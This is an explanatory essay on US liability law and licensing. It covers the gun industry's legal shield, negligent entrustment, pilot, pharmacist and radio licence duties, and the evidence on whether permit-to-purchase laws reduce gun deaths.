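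The Act allows a suit if it falls into one of six categories:

- a court has convicted the seller of knowingly supplying a gun for certain serious crimes, and a victim of the crime is suing;
- the seller is accused of negligent entrustment, which means handing a dangerous thing to someone it should know is likely to misuse it, or of breaking a safety law in a way that counts as negligence in itself;
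- the maker or seller knowingly broke a law on selling or marketing guns, and this was a direct enough cause of the harm;
- the maker or seller broke a contract or warranty;
- a defect in design or manufacture caused an injury during intended or foreseeable use;
- the US Attorney General is enforcing federal gun laws.

Congress limited the category for defects by requiring courts to treat the shooter's act as the sole cause of the harm if someone fired the gun in a deliberate criminal act. Design claims, which the warning doctrines barely affect, therefore fail against a gun maker when the shooting was such a crime. The rule is close to Hart and Honoré's view that a free and deliberate act counts as the cause of the harm that follows, but it leaves much less room than they did for blaming people who provide the opportunity.

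Mexico tried to use the exception for broken sales laws. In 2021 it sued seven American gun makers, alleging that they kept supplying dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, refused to supervise those dealers, and designed guns to appeal to drug cartels. It argued that this was aiding and abetting the dealers' illegal sales. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously threw the case out in June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Justice Elena Kagan accepted that some dealers sell to traffickers, that the makers know it, and that they could do more to stop it. But she wrote that an accomplice must take part in a crime and want it to succeed, and that Mexico had described only indifference. The makers sell to wholesalers, who sell to the dealers, and Mexico had not identified which dealers were selling to traffickers.

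Kagan compared the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the court had upheld in 1943. The pharmacy had sold morphine to a small-town doctor who was distributing it illegally, and it was no defence that he was a doctor. A typical physician needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, while this one was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much of the drug. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and carried on after the Bureau of Narcotics told it that doctors were using it as a source for illegal supply.

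Some states have tried to create duties that gun companies could be sued for breaking. New York requires them to take reasonable precautions against trafficking, theft and "straw" purchases, in which one person buys a gun for another. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear the industry's challenge to that law (Stempel, *US Supreme Court rebuffs challenge to New York law allowing lawsuits against gun industry*, 2026). In September a federal appeals court allowed a challenge to New Jersey's gun liability law to proceed, according to *Lock and [Re-]Loaded* (2026) by Jonathan Turley, a legal scholar who considers that law invalid. The U.S. Senate's draft *Stopping Harmful and Outrageous Torts Act* (2026) would strengthen the federal shield and require courts to dismiss pending suits that it covers.

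### A buyer who passed the check

On 25 June 2012 Janet Delana called a gun shop in Odessa, Missouri. She told the manager, Derrick Dady, that her daughter Colby Weathers was severely mentally ill and had tried to kill herself after buying a gun there the month before. She gave him Weathers's full name, date of birth and social security number, and begged him not to sell her another gun. Two days later Weathers came in, passed the federal background check and bought a gun and ammunition from Dady. Within an hour she shot and killed her father, Tex Delana.

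Dady had recognised her and noticed that she seemed nervous and in a hurry. Charles Doleshal, one of the men behind the business, testified that he trained staff never to refuse a buyer who passed the background check.

In *Delana v. CED Sales, Inc* (2016), the Supreme Court of Missouri unanimously ruled that Janet Delana could not sue for ordinary negligence, because the 2005 Act bars such claims. The Act still applied even though a court had found Weathers not guilty by reason of insanity, because the shooting was an unlawful use of the gun. The ruling fits poorly with Hart and Honoré's argument about free choice, because the state had concluded that Weathers could not appreciate what she was doing.

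The court did allow Delana's claim for negligent entrustment to proceed. The Act defines negligent entrustment by what the seller knows, or reasonably should know, about the person receiving the gun. Passing a background check is some evidence that a buyer is safe, but it does not negate what the buyer's mother has already told the seller. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the shop was at fault, and the shop settled for $2.2 million before any jury ruled.

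Missouri courts had applied the same idea to other goods. In 1920 one held a shopkeeper liable for selling dangerous fireworks to two young children. In 1959 a petrol station was not held liable for selling a small amount of petrol to a boy, because the owner had no reason to think he would do anything dangerous with it. Courts in other states have allowed claims against shops that sold guns to visibly drunk customers.

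Johnson's case and Delana's differ mainly in what the supplier knew about the user. American Standard knew nothing about Johnson personally, so it could rely on what people in his trade generally know. Dady knew a great deal about Weathers. A credential is most useful to a supplier that has no other information about the user, which gives suppliers a reason to avoid finding out more. Courts only partly remove that reason by also considering what suppliers *should* have known.

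### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Rules of this kind also have an economic justification, which doesn't depend on who deserves blame. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that liability should generally fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Someone who expects to pay for an accident will spend money to avoid it, as long as that costs less than the losses it prevents. This is a reasonable defence of the ruling against Johnson, since one more label might have added little to what a certified technician had already been taught. It also counts against the shop in Delana's case, which could have prevented a death by giving up the profit on one sale.

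Suppose each user of a powerful tool poses a 1% risk of $10 million in harm to other people, an expected loss of $100,000 per user. The user can halve the risk by taking care, which costs $15,000. The supplier can cut it by 60% with safeguards that cost $10,000 per user. If both act, each precaution reduces whatever risk the other leaves.

| Who takes precautions | Chance of harm | Cost of precautions | Expected loss | Total cost |
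|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| User only | 0.5% | $15,000 | $50,000 | $65,000 |
| Supplier only | 0.4% | $10,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| Both | 0.2% | $25,000 | $20,000 | $45,000 |

If only the user or the supplier can be liable, it should be the supplier, whose precautions cost less and prevent more loss. But ideally both would take precautions, because once the supplier's safeguards are in place, $15,000 of user care still prevents another $20,000 of expected loss. One way to get both to take precautions is to make users liable if they are careless and the supplier liable for everything else. Users with enough money at stake would spend the $15,000 to avoid a much larger expected bill, and the supplier would pay for the safeguards to reduce the losses it still had to cover.

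If the user alone is liable, a user who could pay the full $10 million would take care, and would also pay the supplier $10,000 for safeguards that save $30,000. But a user who owns $200,000 can lose no more than that, so a 1% chance of an accident has an expected cost to that user of only $2,000. Taking care would save the user $1,000 and cost $15,000, so the user doesn't do it. The supplier, which is not liable, adds no safeguards unless it has some other reason to. The total expected cost stays at $100,000, and strangers bear $98,000 of it.

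Insolvency weakens the incentive to take care. Without safeguards, taking care pays off only for users who own more than $3 million. With safeguards, that threshold rises to $7.5 million because there is less risk left to reduce. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers covered the full $10 million and charged careful users less. Some users would then stop using the tool because the premium was too high, which is sensible if the tool is worth less to them than the harm they would be expected to cause.

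A certificate that makes users careful can still increase harm if it comes with immunity for the supplier. Suppose a supplier is solely liable at first and has added safeguards, so the expected loss is $40,000 and the supplier pays all of it. The legislature then introduces a certificate that makes every user careful, and it excuses suppliers that sell to certified users, leaving the users liable. The supplier drops its safeguards, and the expected loss rises to $50,000. If each user has only $200,000, victims can expect to recover $1,000 of the $50,000 loss and bear the other $49,000 themselves.

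These numbers are invented, and real suppliers have other reasons to keep safeguards, including their reputation and their customers' demands. Safeguards may also make a tool less useful to the many people who would never misuse it. Congress similarly said it was protecting the gun industry to keep lawful customers supplied. And the maker isn't always the one who can prevent harm most easily. A factory that sells through wholesalers may know nothing about a particular buyer, while the dealer can see whether the buyer is drunk. That supports leaving dealers liable, as the 2005 Act partly does, but it doesn't justify excusing a gun maker from a claim about a safer design just because the shooter committed a crime.

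The excuse does least damage when the qualified user is also the person who gets hurt. Johnson risked his own lungs every time he lit a torch, so he had a strong reason to take care however little money he had. A user whose mistakes hurt strangers needs another reason, such as the threat of prison or of losing a licence. In the example without safeguards, losing the licence would have to cost the $200,000 user another $2.8 million before taking care made financial sense. An airline captain's licence might be worth that much over a career, but a credential for a tool used only occasionally would be worth far less.

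## What duties and protections does a licence give its holder?

The fear of losing a licence gives its holder one reason to take care. Federal rules add another by naming the holder as a person responsible for what happens. A licence can also protect its holder, especially when a prosecutor has to prove what the holder was thinking.

### Who answers for a flight, a prescription or a transmission

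The US federal regulation *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft and gives them final authority over it. In an emergency that needs immediate action, the pilot may break other flight rules as far as the emergency requires, but must then send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one.

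AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, compares the power of the pilot in command to that of a captain in the days of sailing ships. The duty comes with the role on a particular flight, so two people in a cockpit may hold the same licence, but only the pilot in command has the final say.

A pilot who is "directly responsible" doesn't have to pay for every crash. When victims sue a pilot, American courts ask whether the pilot was careless, much as they would with a driver. The rule also doesn't release airlines from their own legal duty to operate with the highest possible degree of safety, or manufacturers from having to show that their designs meet minimum standards. So it doesn't justify blaming a pilot alone for a crash that a faulty aircraft helped to cause.

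According to the eCFR's *Purpose of issue of prescription*, a prescription for a controlled drug, such as an opioid, is valid only if a practitioner issued it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of professional practice. The prescriber is responsible for proper prescribing and dispensing, but the pharmacist who fills the prescription has a "corresponding responsibility". An order that fails the validity test isn't legally a prescription, and both the person who issued it and anyone who knowingly filled it face penalties under the drug laws.

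Suppose a doctor sells signed prescriptions for cash, and a pharmacist realises this when dozens of strangers bring in identical ones. If the pharmacist fills them anyway, both have broken the law, and the doctor's signature doesn't excuse the pharmacist. If the doctor sends only one, with a believable dose, the pharmacist probably can't tell, and only the doctor is guilty. Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) describes this as having at least two gatekeepers. A drug maker can often meet its duty to warn by informing the doctor, but a pharmacist can't pass on the duty to refuse a sham prescription in the same way.

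Amateur radio has a similar rule for people who share equipment. Every station needs a licensee, and whenever it transmits it also needs a control operator, who must normally hold a licence too. When these are different people, such as when one amateur uses another's transmitter, the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) makes both equally responsible for operating the station properly.

The licensee of an amateur radio station must choose its control operator. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) will presume that the licensee was operating the station unless the station's records show otherwise, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Station licensee responsibilities*. An amateur who lends a transmitter without recording it may therefore have to answer for the borrower's conduct. Under the eCFR's *Control operator duties*, the borrower, as control operator, must ensure that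 the station works properly at all times and may use only the privileges of his own class of licence.

The pharmacy and radio rules both make a second person responsible without releasing the first. A prescriber remains responsible after a pharmacist checks the prescription, and a station's licensee remains responsible after handing the microphone to another licensed amateur. This is close to Zimmerman's view that several people can each be fully responsible for one harm. Continued responsibility also gives licensees a reason to be careful about whom they let use their stations.

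Amateurs must also keep their contact details current. The rules in the eCFR require each licence to show the holder's correct name, postal address and email address. If the FCC's letters come back because these details are out of date, the holder can lose the licence, even without ever having interfered with anyone's signal.

### When a licence protects its holder

Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn were doctors licensed to prescribe controlled drugs. Juries convicted both of distributing drugs unlawfully through their prescriptions. The statute makes it a crime for any person to knowingly or intentionally distribute a controlled drug, "except as authorized". Dineen Gillespie points out in *Ruan v. United States* that prosecutors use it against street dealers as well as doctors. Unlike a street dealer, a doctor has an authorisation, and the dispute was over what prosecutors must prove about a doctor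 who has gone beyond it.

Under Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ruan v. United States* (2022), a doctor charged with unlawfully prescribing controlled drugs must first produce some evidence of having acted with authorisation. The government must then prove beyond a reasonable doubt that the doctor knew the conduct was unauthorised, or intended it to be. Proving that the doctor knowingly wrote the prescription isn't enough.

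Breyer reasoned that criminal law generally punishes conscious wrongdoing, and that authorisation separates a doctor's ordinary work from drug dealing. The regulation's phrase "legitimate medical purpose" is also vague, so a doctor could break the rule without realising it. If honest mistakes could lead to prison, doctors might stop writing lawful prescriptions that come close to breaking the rule.

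The government proposed, as a compromise, that jurors ask whether the doctor had made an objectively reasonable effort to practise properly. The majority rejected this because a doctor's guilt would then depend on what an imaginary reasonable doctor would have thought. It also rejected the government's warning that bad doctors would escape conviction by claiming eccentric views about medicine.

All nine justices voted to set aside the appeal rulings that had upheld the convictions. But Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas and in part by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, argued that authorisation was an exception to the crime, not one of its elements. The Court did not acquit either doctor and left the appeal courts to decide whether the jury instructions had been wrong and, if so, whether the error had made any difference.

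California's judges had held Johnson, the air-conditioning technician, to what his trade generally knows, but Ruan's case depended on what the doctor himself knew. A qualification can therefore count against its holder in a suit for damages, because courts expect a trained person to know more, but give them a defence in a prosecution.

The ruling interprets a criminal statute, so a doctor who wins on this ground can still lose a malpractice suit or face a licensing board. The ruling may also help some pharmacists. The FDA Law Blog's *Good Doc, Bad Doc* (2022) argued that it has implications for them because of their corresponding responsibility for the prescriptions they fill. However, the pharmacy rule already punishes only those who "knowingly" fill a sham prescription.

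Other licences offer smaller protections. A pilot whom the FAA accuses of breaking a rule can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency that acts as judge. In *FAA v. Merrell*, however, the U.S. Court of Appeals reversed the Board's dismissal of a case against an airline captain because the Board had not deferred to the FAA's reading of its own rules. Radio amateurs get some protection from their neighbours' complaints, since towns may regulate their antennas but must reasonably accommodate amateur communications.

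### Harm done without a licence

In March 1923 Clara Brown went to Francis Shyne, a chiropractor in Utica, New York, for laryngitis. Shyne had no licence to practise medicine, so treating her was a crime under New York law. At her ninth visit, she said, he pressed hard on her spine and twisted her head violently one way and then the other. Her arms and legs went numb, and she remained partly paralysed.

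In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), the New York Court of Appeals ruled four to two that the trial judge was wrong to tell jurors they could treat Shyne's missing licence as some evidence of negligence. The jury had awarded Brown $10,000, and the court ordered a new trial.

Judge Irving Lehman, for the majority, accepted that the licensing law existed to protect patients from unskilled practitioners. But he wrote that a licence "confers no additional skill upon the practitioner". If Shyne had treated Brown with proper skill and care, his lack of a licence had not hurt her, and if he had treated her badly, a licence would not have made the same treatment safer. To win, Brown had to show that he had fallen short of the standard of qualified practitioners and that this had injured her.

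Lehman held that anyone who offers to treat the sick must meet the standard of those who do so lawfully, so Shyne could not ask a jury to make allowances for his lack of training. Lehman also accepted that a missing licence can affect how serious the fault is. In an earlier manslaughter case, an unlicensed chiropractor had treated a child with diphtheria by manipulating the spine, and the child died. The prosecution had proved negligence by other evidence, and the missing licence helped to show that the negligence was serious enough to be a crime.

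Judge Frederick Crane dissented. He argued that the legislature had banned unlicensed practice to prevent this kind of injury, and that Brown had no easy way to check Shyne's qualifications. One of Shyne's own experts had testified that adjusting the spine could cure cancer, smallpox and diabetes. Crane thought it strange for courts to judge a man by the standard of licensed physicians when the law forbade him to act as one. He would have gone further than the trial judge and held Shyne liable for any injury his illegal treatment caused, even without negligence.

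An invented example helps show what each judge got right. Suppose that in every 1,000 treatments, licensed practitioners injure one patient through carelessness and one despite taking care, while unlicensed practitioners injure three through carelessness and one despite taking care. If jurors know only that an unlicensed practitioner injured a patient, the chance that he was careless is three in four, compared with one in two for a licensed practitioner.

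On these numbers, Crane was right that the missing licence is some evidence of carelessness. It isn't proof, because one in four of the patients injured by unlicensed practitioners had careful treatment. Half the patients injured by licensed practitioners had careless treatment, so a licence doesn't prove care either. Lehman answered Crane that the missing licence added little because the jurors had heard about Shyne's training and what he did to Brown's neck, which was better evidence than the averages.

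Courts are much stricter about some other broken laws. According to the *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), the American Law Institute's influential summary of the law, people are negligent if, without an excuse, they break a statute designed to prevent the type of accident they cause and to protect the type of person they harm. This is called negligence per se, meaning that the violation itself counts as carelessness. LSU's *Negligence Per Se*, a law teaching page, gives the example of someone driving without headlights who hits a child at night.

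Licensing laws are usually an exception. Bexis (2007), a lawyer who writes about the defence of drug and device makers, lists statutes that merely require a licence among those that can't support negligence per se. The legal scholar Charles Gregory explained why in a 1951 article quoted in *Amdahl v. Sarges*. Breaking a headlight law is a way of driving badly, because the law sets a standard for how to drive. A licence requirement sets no such standard, and an unlicensed driver may be excellent. Similarly, a doctor's skill doesn't change when their licence expires.

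Some judges have disagreed with Gregory. In the Arizona case *Tellez v. Saban*, a dissenting judge used his argument, but the majority gave more weight to a missing driving licence. In *Whipple v. Grandchamp*, another case about an unlicensed chiropractor, the Massachusetts judges read their state's medical licensing law as giving damages to people injured as a result of a violation.

New York's legislature later changed the rule for medicine. Under the New York State Senate's *Physician, dentist, podiatrist, chiropractor and nurse* (2014), practising medicine without authorisation is "prima facie evidence of negligence" if the treatment helped to cause an injury. Such evidence is enough to support a finding of negligence unless the defendant answers it convincingly. A patient like Brown must still show that the treatment hurt her, but Shyne would have to persuade the jury that he had been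 careful. The change doesn't apply to unlicensed pilots or drivers.

Holding a licence doesn't create a legal presumption that the holder acted with care. Patients win malpractice suits against licensed doctors, and *Regulatory Standards and Products Liability* explains that in product cases, courts treat a maker's compliance with safety regulations only as evidence that it was careful. A doctor who loses a malpractice suit doesn't necessarily lose their licence. According to New York's education department (NYSED), which licenses professionals, a single act of ordinary negligence isn't professional misconduct, but allowing an unlicensed person to do licensed work is, even if nobody gets hurt.

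### Does the certifier answer for a bad certificate?

If a licence or certificate persuades people that something is safe, they may want to blame the issuer when it proves unsafe. On 11 July 1973 a fire started in a rear lavatory of a Boeing 707 that the Brazilian airline Varig was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The pilots landed the plane, but smoke and poisonous gases killed 124 of the 135 people on board. The airline and the victims' families sued the US government. They argued that the bin for used towels could not contain a fire, although the rules required it to, and that federal officials had been negligent when they certified the design in 1958.

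The Supreme Court heard their case together with one about an air taxi that caught fire and crashed near Las Vegas in 1968, killing four people. The fire came from a badly installed fuel line to a cabin heater, which the FAA had approved. The owner had relied partly on that approval when he bought the plane. There was no sign that a government inspector had ever looked at the heater or at the Boeing's towel bin.

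The U.S. Supreme Court (1984) unanimously ruled against the victims. Federal law lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over a "discretionary function", broadly a decision that calls for a judgment about policy. The FAA had fewer than 400 engineers and could not check everything, so it made spot checks and delegated much of the inspection to private engineers, who usually worked for the manufacturers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that deciding how much to check was a policy judgment, and so were the choices inspectors made while carrying out the spot checks. The FAA's duty was to promote air safety, "not to insure it". The manufacturer and operator were responsible for making sure an aircraft met the rules.

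The ruling in *United States v. Varig* covered aircraft, not the people who fly them, and it did not protect every mistake by an official. Rice (1985) complained that it had made the law on negligent inspections more confusing. In 1988, in a case about a baby who caught polio from a licensed vaccine, the U.S. Supreme Court said that the exception covers only decisions based on public policy. It therefore does not cover an official who skips a compulsory step. Even so, in *Holbrook v. United States*, a federal appeals court applied the exception to an FAA inspector's certification of a single aircraft.

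A court reached a different legal conclusion in a case about a pilot's own certificate, though the pilot still lost. D. Ross Beins flew for United Air Lines until a brain haemorrhage in 1974 damaged his sight. Between 1976 and 1978 the FAA refused him a medical certificate five times. In December 1979 he sued the government for negligently keeping him out of work. While that suit was pending, he won an appeal against the last refusal, and in January 1981 he received a certificate that let him fly commercially again.

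In *Beins v. United States* (1982), the D.C. Circuit held that the exception blocked only part of the pilot's claim. He could sue over how officials applied fixed medical standards, such as the requirement for normal fields of vision, because checking a pilot against them involved no policy judgment. He could also sue if officials had been careless in gathering and evaluating his medical evidence. But he could not sue over the final decision on whether his neurological condition made him unsafe to fly, because that meant weighing risks to the public. The trial judge had found no negligence, and the D.C. Circuit upheld that finding.

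Beins therefore involved a pilot suing over a certificate wrongly refused, rather than a victim suing over one wrongly granted. It came before the Varig ruling, though its distinction between fixed standards and policy judgments fits the 1988 decision well. In *Harr v. United States*, the D.C. Circuit repeated that the FAA must certify anyone who meets the medical standards. A judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on that principle after Varig, in *Seiler v. United States* (1987).

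None of these cases settles whether the government is liable when the FAA passes an unfit pilot who then kills somebody. The victims would have a better argument if an official had ignored a compulsory eye test than if a doctor had underestimated the risk of a seizure. They would still have to prove that the official owed them a duty under state law and that the mistake caused the crash.

Private certifiers can't use the government's exception. In the Varig case, the appeals court reasoned that a private inspector who carelessly certified an aircraft would be liable under California's "Good Samaritan" rule, which requires reasonable care from anyone who takes on a task to protect others. The Supreme Court did not decide whether that was correct. A company that checks its own customers could therefore be sued where a federal agency would be immune.

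### The four licences compared

A gun purchase permit changes its holder's legal position less than the other three licences do. It makes a purchase lawful, but it doesn't put the holder in charge of anything, as the others do with a flight, a prescription or a station. A permit holder who shoots someone has no better defence than any other gun owner. The permit may help the dealer more, but Delana's case showed that it doesn't help a dealer who knows the buyer is dangerous.

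| Licence | Duty added | Protection gained | Who else stays liable | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot certificate | Direct responsibility for the aircraft when in command | May break flight rules in an emergency; can appeal against FAA penalties | Airline and manufacturer, if at fault; the FAA rarely | Suspension or revocation |
| Gun purchase permit | Little beyond the duties of any gun owner | Lawful purchase | Dealer, for negligent entrustment or for knowingly breaking sales laws; the manufacturer rarely | Refusal or loss of the permit |
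| Pharmacist's licence | Corresponding responsibility for every controlled-drug prescription filled | Authority to dispense; under the prescription rule, penalties only for knowingly filling a sham | Prescriber | Criminal penalties; discipline by the state board |
| Amateur radio licence | Proper operation of the station; presumed to be its operator | Right to transmit; reasonable accommodation of antennas | Control operator, equally with the licensee | Fine, suspension or revocation |

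## Does licensing gun buyers reduce deaths?

A gun purchase permit adds little to its holder's legal duties, so any lives it saves must come mainly from changing who gets a gun and how quickly. Of the 48,830 Americans who died of gunshot injuries in 2021, 53.9% killed themselves and 42.9% died by homicide, according to Doucette, Meyerson and colleagues (2024) in *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*.

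### What a permit adds to a check at the counter

US federal law doesn't require a licence to buy or own a gun. Someone who buys from a licensed dealer fills in a form, and the dealer asks the FBI for a background check, which usually takes minutes. If the FBI hasn't finished after three business days, the sale can go ahead. Federal law doesn't require background checks for private sales, though 21 states and the District of Columbia require them for most private handgun sales.

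Under a permit-to-purchase law, a buyer must apply to the state or local police for a permit before dealing with any seller. Buyers often have to apply in person and give fingerprints. The police search local, state and federal records, and the buyer has to wait for the result. Some states also require a safety course. Siegel (2024), in *Universal Background Checks, Permit Requirements, and Firearm Homicide Rates*, argues that the state records matter because they are better at revealing restraining orders, stalking offences and minor violent crimes that bar someone from owning a gun.

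RAND's *How Gun Policies Affect Gun Industry Outcomes* notes that in some states a permit also exempts its holder from further background checks for up to five years. Someone convicted of assault in the permit's second year could keep buying guns there unless the police withdrew the permit.

The number of states with these laws depends on the definition. The campaign group Giffords lists thirteen states with permits to purchase, while Doucette and colleagues counted eight that licensed handgun buyers in 2024. Siegel found seven that required a permit for every type of gun in 2022.

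### RAND's grades

RAND, an American research organisation, has spent a decade grading the research on US gun laws. The fifth edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy* (January 2026), covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. It reports "increased confidence" that permit laws may reduce total and firearm homicides.

Its wording is careful because the grade is still low. RAND's highest grade is "supportive", followed by "moderate" and then "limited". RAND calls the evidence "inconclusive" when the studies don't settle the direction of a policy's effect. The table gives the 2026 grades as Napoletano (2026) summarised them in *What 30 years of US gun policy research actually reveals*, and two older grades from RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020).

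| Policy | Outcome | Grade | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit to purchase | Fewer total and firearm homicides | Limited | 2026 |
| Permit to purchase | Fewer or less deadly mass shootings | Limited | 2026 |
| Permit to purchase | Fewer suicides among adults | Limited | 2020 |
| Checks on private sales | Fewer total homicides | Moderate | 2026 |
| Waiting periods | Fewer firearm suicides and total homicides | Moderate | 2026 |
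| Easier permits to carry a gun in public | More homicides and violent crime | Supportive | 2026 |
| Safety training requirements | Any | Inconclusive | 2020 |

RAND's grade for mass shootings is fairly new. The Trace (2024), a news outlet that covers gun violence, reported that in earlier editions RAND had found either inconclusive evidence or no studies good enough to include.

Other graders are less cautious. County Health Rankings' *Firearm licensing laws* calls the evidence that licensing reduces firearm homicides and suicides "strong". Part of its case is that states with permit laws have lower death rates. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, because those states may have had lower rates before they passed the laws.

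### Comparing states before and after

Siegel tried to get around that problem with a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a state's homicide rate after a new law with the change over the same years in states without the law. This removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of anything that affected the whole country in a particular year. Siegel used data on 48 states from 1976 to 2022 and adjusted for poverty, unemployment, imprisonment, alcohol consumption and some other gun laws.

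States that required a permit for all guns had firearm homicide rates 18.3% lower than the comparison predicted. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 1.9% to 32.0% lower. In a state of six million people with the study's average firearm homicide rate of 4.3 per 100,000, that would mean about 47 fewer deaths a year out of 258, though the reduction could be anywhere from 5 to 83.

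Universal background checks without a permit requirement were associated with a 3.7% higher firearm homicide rate. The interval ran from 5.3% lower to 13.6% higher, so Siegel could not distinguish this from no effect.

This seems to clash with RAND's grades, which are higher for checks on private sales than for permits. One possible explanation, from Siegel, is that until recently most researchers didn't separate checks at the counter from those police make before issuing a permit. Some of the benefit that earlier studies credited to universal checks may therefore have come from states with permits.

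Siegel also looked at homicides without guns, since a gun permit law should have little effect on stabbings. An equal drop in those would probably have meant that something else was reducing violence. Non-gun homicides were 4.5% lower, with an interval from 14.4% lower to 6.6% higher, which is compatible with no change.

A harder problem is that states may pass permit laws when their homicide rates are already falling. Siegel acknowledges that the study therefore can't establish cause and effect, but replies that its method would not attribute to the law a decline that continued at the same pace.

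The reply is too strong. Suppose a state's rate falls by 0.1 per 100,000 each year, from 6.0 in the first year to 4.1 in the twentieth, while the rate in other states stays flat. Halfway through, the state passes a permit law that has no effect. Its average rate is 5.55 in the ten years before the law and 4.55 in the ten years after, so a simple comparison shows an 18% fall. Siegel's statistical adjustments could shrink this error but would not remove it. Before the laws took effect, rates were changing at a similar pace to those elsewhere in only half of the adopting states, and at a moderately different pace in the rest.

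### Building a comparison state

Researchers can also study one state at a time using the synthetic control method. Connecticut began requiring handgun permits in 1995. No other state is quite like it, so researchers combine several states without such a law, perhaps 50% of one, 30% of another and 20% of a third, choosing the mixture whose gun deaths best match Connecticut's before 1995. The gap between Connecticut and the mixture after 1995 is the estimated effect of the law. To see whether a gap that size could easily arise by chance, researchers repeat the exercise on states that didn't change their laws.

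*Synthetic Control Methodology for Examining Firearm Policy* (Degli Esposti, Wiebe and colleagues, 2022) reviewed four studies of this kind, all of which looked at Connecticut's law or Missouri's 2007 repeal of its permit law.

| Change in law | Outcome | Estimated effect | Years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut adopts permits | Firearm homicide | 40% lower | 1984–2005 |
| Connecticut adopts permits | Firearm homicide | 28% lower | 1985–2017 |
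| Connecticut adopts permits | Firearm suicide | 15% lower | 1981–2012 |
| Connecticut adopts permits | Firearm suicide | 33% lower | 1985–2017 |
| Missouri repeals permits | Firearm homicide | 47% higher | 1985–2017 |
| Missouri repeals permits | Firearm suicide | 16% higher | 1981–2012 |
| Missouri repeals permits | Firearm suicide | 24% higher | 1985–2017 |
| Missouri repeals permits | Firearm suicide, ages 19 to 24 | 22% higher | 1999–2018 |

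Deaths fell when one state introduced permits and rose when another abolished them, which is reassuring because a nationwide trend would not easily produce both results. The size of the effect is much less certain, since the two estimates for suicide in Connecticut differ by a factor of two. The study that produced the 15% and 16% figures also projected each state's own earlier trend forward, and this reproduced the fall in Connecticut but not the rise in Missouri.

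Degli Esposti and colleagues call this evidence compelling but point out that it comes from only two states. The studies are also not very independent, because a small group of researchers wrote most of them.

### People who survived

Doucette and colleagues, from a gun violence research centre at Johns Hopkins University, looked instead at people admitted to hospital with gunshot injuries between 2000 and 2016. They applied a refined version of the synthetic control method to three states. Maryland introduced licences for handgun buyers in 2013, Missouri abolished them, and Michigan stopped requiring them for purchases from dealers but kept them for private sales.

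Admissions fell by 32.3% in Maryland and rose by 35.7% in Missouri, relative to mixtures of comparison states. The standard errors imply ranges of roughly 17% to 48% for Maryland's fall and 12% to 60% for Missouri's rise. Michigan had no detectable change. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if each comparison state had changed its law, none showed as large a fall as Maryland or as large a rise as Missouri.

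The Missouri estimate depends heavily on North Carolina, which made up 74% of the mixture. Without it the estimated rise was somewhat smaller and the standard error more than doubled, so the result was no longer statistically significant. In 2004 Missouri had also made it easier to carry a concealed gun, and the researchers could not separate the effects of the two laws. They had only three years of data after Maryland's change. In both states the gap with the comparison mixture had begun to open slightly before the law changed, so something else may have contributed to it.

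If licences save lives mainly by controlling private sales, dropping them in shops might do little harm, which could explain Michigan's result. The state removed the licence only for purchases from gun shops, where buyers still had to pass the federal check. In a survey of gun owners that Doucette and colleagues cite, 87% of those who had bought from a dealer had gone through a background check, compared with 23% of those who got a gun from a friend or acquaintance.

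Universal background checks, like licensing, cover private sales, but they have a poor record. One explanation is that people ignore them. Degli Esposti and colleagues note that many county law enforcement officials in Colorado said they would not enforce the state's law, and that opponents in Washington held an "I will not comply" rally. A permit may be easier to enforce because an honest private seller only has to ask to see it. It may also deter people from buying guns for someone else. In a survey of people with experience of Baltimore's underground gun market, 40% said guns had become harder to find after Maryland's 2013 law.

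### Vetting or training?

Permit laws often combine a background check with a safety course, and few studies can separate the effects of the two. RAND concluded in 2020 that the evidence on training requirements was inconclusive. Most of the other evidence concerns permits to carry a concealed gun in public rather than permits to buy one.

States have been loosening the rules on carrying guns for decades. Many moved first to "shall-issue" permits, which officials must grant to anyone who meets basic criteria, and then to permitless carry, which removes the application, the accompanying check and often a training requirement. The switch to permitless carry may end vetting and training together, so a later rise in violence would not show which of them had mattered.

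Local officials in some states could use their judgment to refuse a permit to carry a gun until the US Supreme Court ruled against such discretion in 2022. In *Beyond Bruen*, Donohue, Benavides and colleagues (2024) asked whether training could replace that judgment. They examined violent crime, gun theft and accidental shootings, and concluded that stricter training requirements could not offset the effects of issuing permits more freely.

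A safety course might prevent someone from leaving a loaded pistol within a child's reach, but murderers and people who kill themselves seldom lack technical knowledge. Vetting should therefore do more than training to reduce murder and suicide, the two largest categories of gun death, and the research mildly supports this. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Guns in Public*, carry permits also help the police tell lawful carriers from unlawful ones, a benefit that disappears with permitless carry. *Guns in Public* also cautions that most research groups permitless carry with shall-issue laws, so less is known about permitless carry than the volume of research suggests.

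### Few changes, and many at once

Few of the fifty states have changed their permit laws in recent decades. According to Doucette and colleagues, only Connecticut and Maryland adopted licensing for handgun buyers in the past thirty years and still had it in 2024. RAND's *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* explains that small numbers make any effect hard to detect, especially for outcomes as rare as mass shootings. States also tend to adopt several gun laws together, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one.

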